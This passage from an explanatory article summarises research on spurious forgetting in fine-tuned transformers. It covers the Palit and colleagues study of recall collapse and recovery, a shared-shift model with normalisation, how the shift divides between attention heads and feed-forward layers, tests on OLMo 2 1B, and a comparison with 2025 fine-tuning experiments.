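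The small network has to store much more information per weight than the biography model, though. Its pairs contain about 40,000 bits, and it has at most roughly 33,000 weights, which works out to about 1.2 bits per weight. The biography model has to store less than 0.1 bits per weight (author's arithmetic). New associations may therefore interfere with old ones more in the small network.

Attention patterns can also stay stable while the matrices that determine what the heads copy change. The evidence therefore suggests that the stored content changed, but it doesn't establish that the feed-forward layers alone are responsible.

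### Recall that returns by itself

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, October 2026) gives reason to doubt that a model has overwritten the facts it can no longer recall. In the study, a model forgot facts about people it had learned about earlier, then partly recovered them while training only on new people. This is a form of spurious forgetting, in which a model stops producing a fact that remains in its weights.

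Palit and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on two populations, A and B, with 2,000 people each. They split the possible values of every attribute into two halves, so that A's cities, employers and other values never occurred in B. The main model had attention layers but no feed-forward layers. Once it recalled every fact, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people from one of two sets:

- **Set C** drew its attribute values from both halves. Recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily.
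- **Set B′** drew its values only from B's half. Recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A went through three stages.

In the first stage, collapse, recall of A fell to 12 per cent before the model had learned most of the new facts. In the second, recovery, part of the lost recall returned as the model learned the new people, although nobody from A appeared in the data. In the third, erosion, recall declined slowly and did not recover again.

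The facts about A were still present at the lowest point. When the researchers ranked only the values in A's half, the right answer still came first for 86 per cent of facts. Each half contains about 64 to 110 values, so random ranking would put the right one first less than 2 per cent of the time (author's arithmetic).

A small example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose Nora belongs to A, and that Lima and Oslo are in A's half of the cities and Quito is in B's. Fine-tuning on B′ teaches the model to favour B's cities, and this preference spreads to everyone:

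| City | Score before fine-tuning | Score at the lowest point | Score without the shared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Oslo | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Quito | 3 | 10 | 3 |

The model now answers "Quito", but Lima still ranks above Oslo. Subtracting the 7 points that all of B's cities gained restores the right answer. Palit and colleagues did the equivalent in the transformer by subtracting the average change in the scores of A's facts. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow erosion remained.

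### Why the shared change grows and then shrinks

To explain the three stages, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory with two weight matrices. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

where μ is a direction common to all keys, eᵢ is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In biographies, the common part could come from phrases such as "was born in", which appear with everyone's name. The first matrix turns the key into an internal vector. The network then rescales this vector to a fixed length, a step called normalisation, and the second matrix turns it into scores for the possible answers.

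At the start of fine-tuning, all the new facts require a move towards B's half of the answers. Because all keys share μ, the internal vectors for old facts move with those for new ones. Normalisation strengthens this effect because it fixes the total length, so a longer common part leaves less room for the part that identifies each fact.

The length s of this common shift changes in proportion to

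σ · m_common − s · m_specific

σ is the length of the part specific to each new fact. The margin m_common is positive when moving along the shared direction would improve the predictions for the new facts, and m_specific is positive when their specific parts favour the right answers.

At first m_specific is negative, because the model confidently gives wrong answers about the new people. Shrinking the specific parts reduces these errors, so s grows. Once the model has learned about the new people, m_specific becomes positive and m_common is close to zero. The common shift now interferes with correct answers about them, so training reduces it, and the facts about A become retrievable again. The wrong answers about the new people therefore contribute to the collapse, and correcting them leads to the recovery.

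This memory showed the pattern only when all three ingredients were present. When the keys had less in common, or when the new answers came from both halves, forgetting was only gradual. Without normalisation, the collapse was permanent.

Recovery is incomplete mainly because the force that reduces the shift fades as the errors on new facts disappear, and because some of the preference for B's answers remains in the second matrix. Each new fact also moves the old vectors in slightly different directions, and these changes cause the erosion because nothing reverses them. When the memory got a fact about A wrong, it gave the answer for the most similar new key twice as often as the answer for a random new key.

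### Storage in attention heads as well as feed-forward layers

The main transformer had no feed-forward layers, so a collapse doesn't require them either. Palit and colleagues reset groups of weights to their pre-fine-tuning values to see how much each group contributed to the common shift. The matrices that determine what attention heads copy accounted for 84 per cent of the shift, and the matrices that determine where heads attend accounted for 11 per cent.

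A second version of the model had feed-forward layers. Recall of A fell to 53 per cent, recovered to 93 per cent and then declined to 75 per cent. The feed-forward layers and the copying matrices each carried nearly half of the common shift, while the matrices that determine where to attend carried 3 per cent. This supports the earlier conclusion that attention patterns are not the main problem. It also suggests that the change in content affects attention heads as well as feed-forward layers.

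### The same test in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, on new facts and tested it on 422 old ones, most of which it had known beforehand. The new facts were either about invented people, with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, or about real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

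The researchers tested whether the old facts remained in the weights by removing one direction from the change fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. They chose the direction that accounted for the most change, since the common shift should dominate it early on. The edit used none of the old facts and no further training. Recall of the old facts was 87 per cent before fine-tuning.

| New facts | Step | New facts recalled | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit |
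|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 3% | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 90% | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 46% | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 100% | 55% | 79% |

With invented people, recall of the old facts fell when the model had learned almost nothing new, then partly recovered. With products, recall never recovered during training, but the edit restored much of what had been lost. Palit and colleagues think the results differ because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping and training doesn't reverse it. But the two sets of facts differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

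The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, for example from 90 to 40 per cent for the invented people at step 400. But it did more than undo part of the fine-tuning. In the product runs, the edited model recalled 34 per cent of the new facts and 88 per cent of the old ones. When the unedited model reached 34 per cent on the new facts, it recalled only 73 per cent of the old ones. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

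### Was the earlier collapse also a loss of access?

These results don't settle what happened in the 2025 fine-tuning experiments. Zucchet and colleagues generated their new people the same way as the original ones, so the attribute values came from the same lists. That resembles set C, which caused slow forgetting rather than a collapse in the 2026 study. The 2025 model also stored facts about 64,000 people instead of 4,000, so new associations may have done more damage to old ones.

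The replay results also differ between the two studies. Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of 128 old facts in the small associative memory and measured recall of the rest. Replay raised the lowest point from 17 to 50 per cent, but the final score only from 54 to 62 per cent. Zucchet and colleagues found that replay helped the final result more than it reduced the initial drop. However, their replay drew on the whole original population, so it could repair facts about individuals directly, whereas Palit and colleagues tested only facts that were not replayed.

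Even a permanent drop in recall therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the facts. The 2025 experiment needs a closer measurement at the point where recall is lowest. For each of the original 64,000 people, researchers could record how highly the right city ranks among all 800, then subtract the average change in each city's score and rank the cities again. If "Lima" returned to the top for Nora, fine-tuning had hidden her birthplace. If it stayed near a random position, fine-tuning might have erased the fact, although the model could still hold it in a form that this correction doesn't recover.
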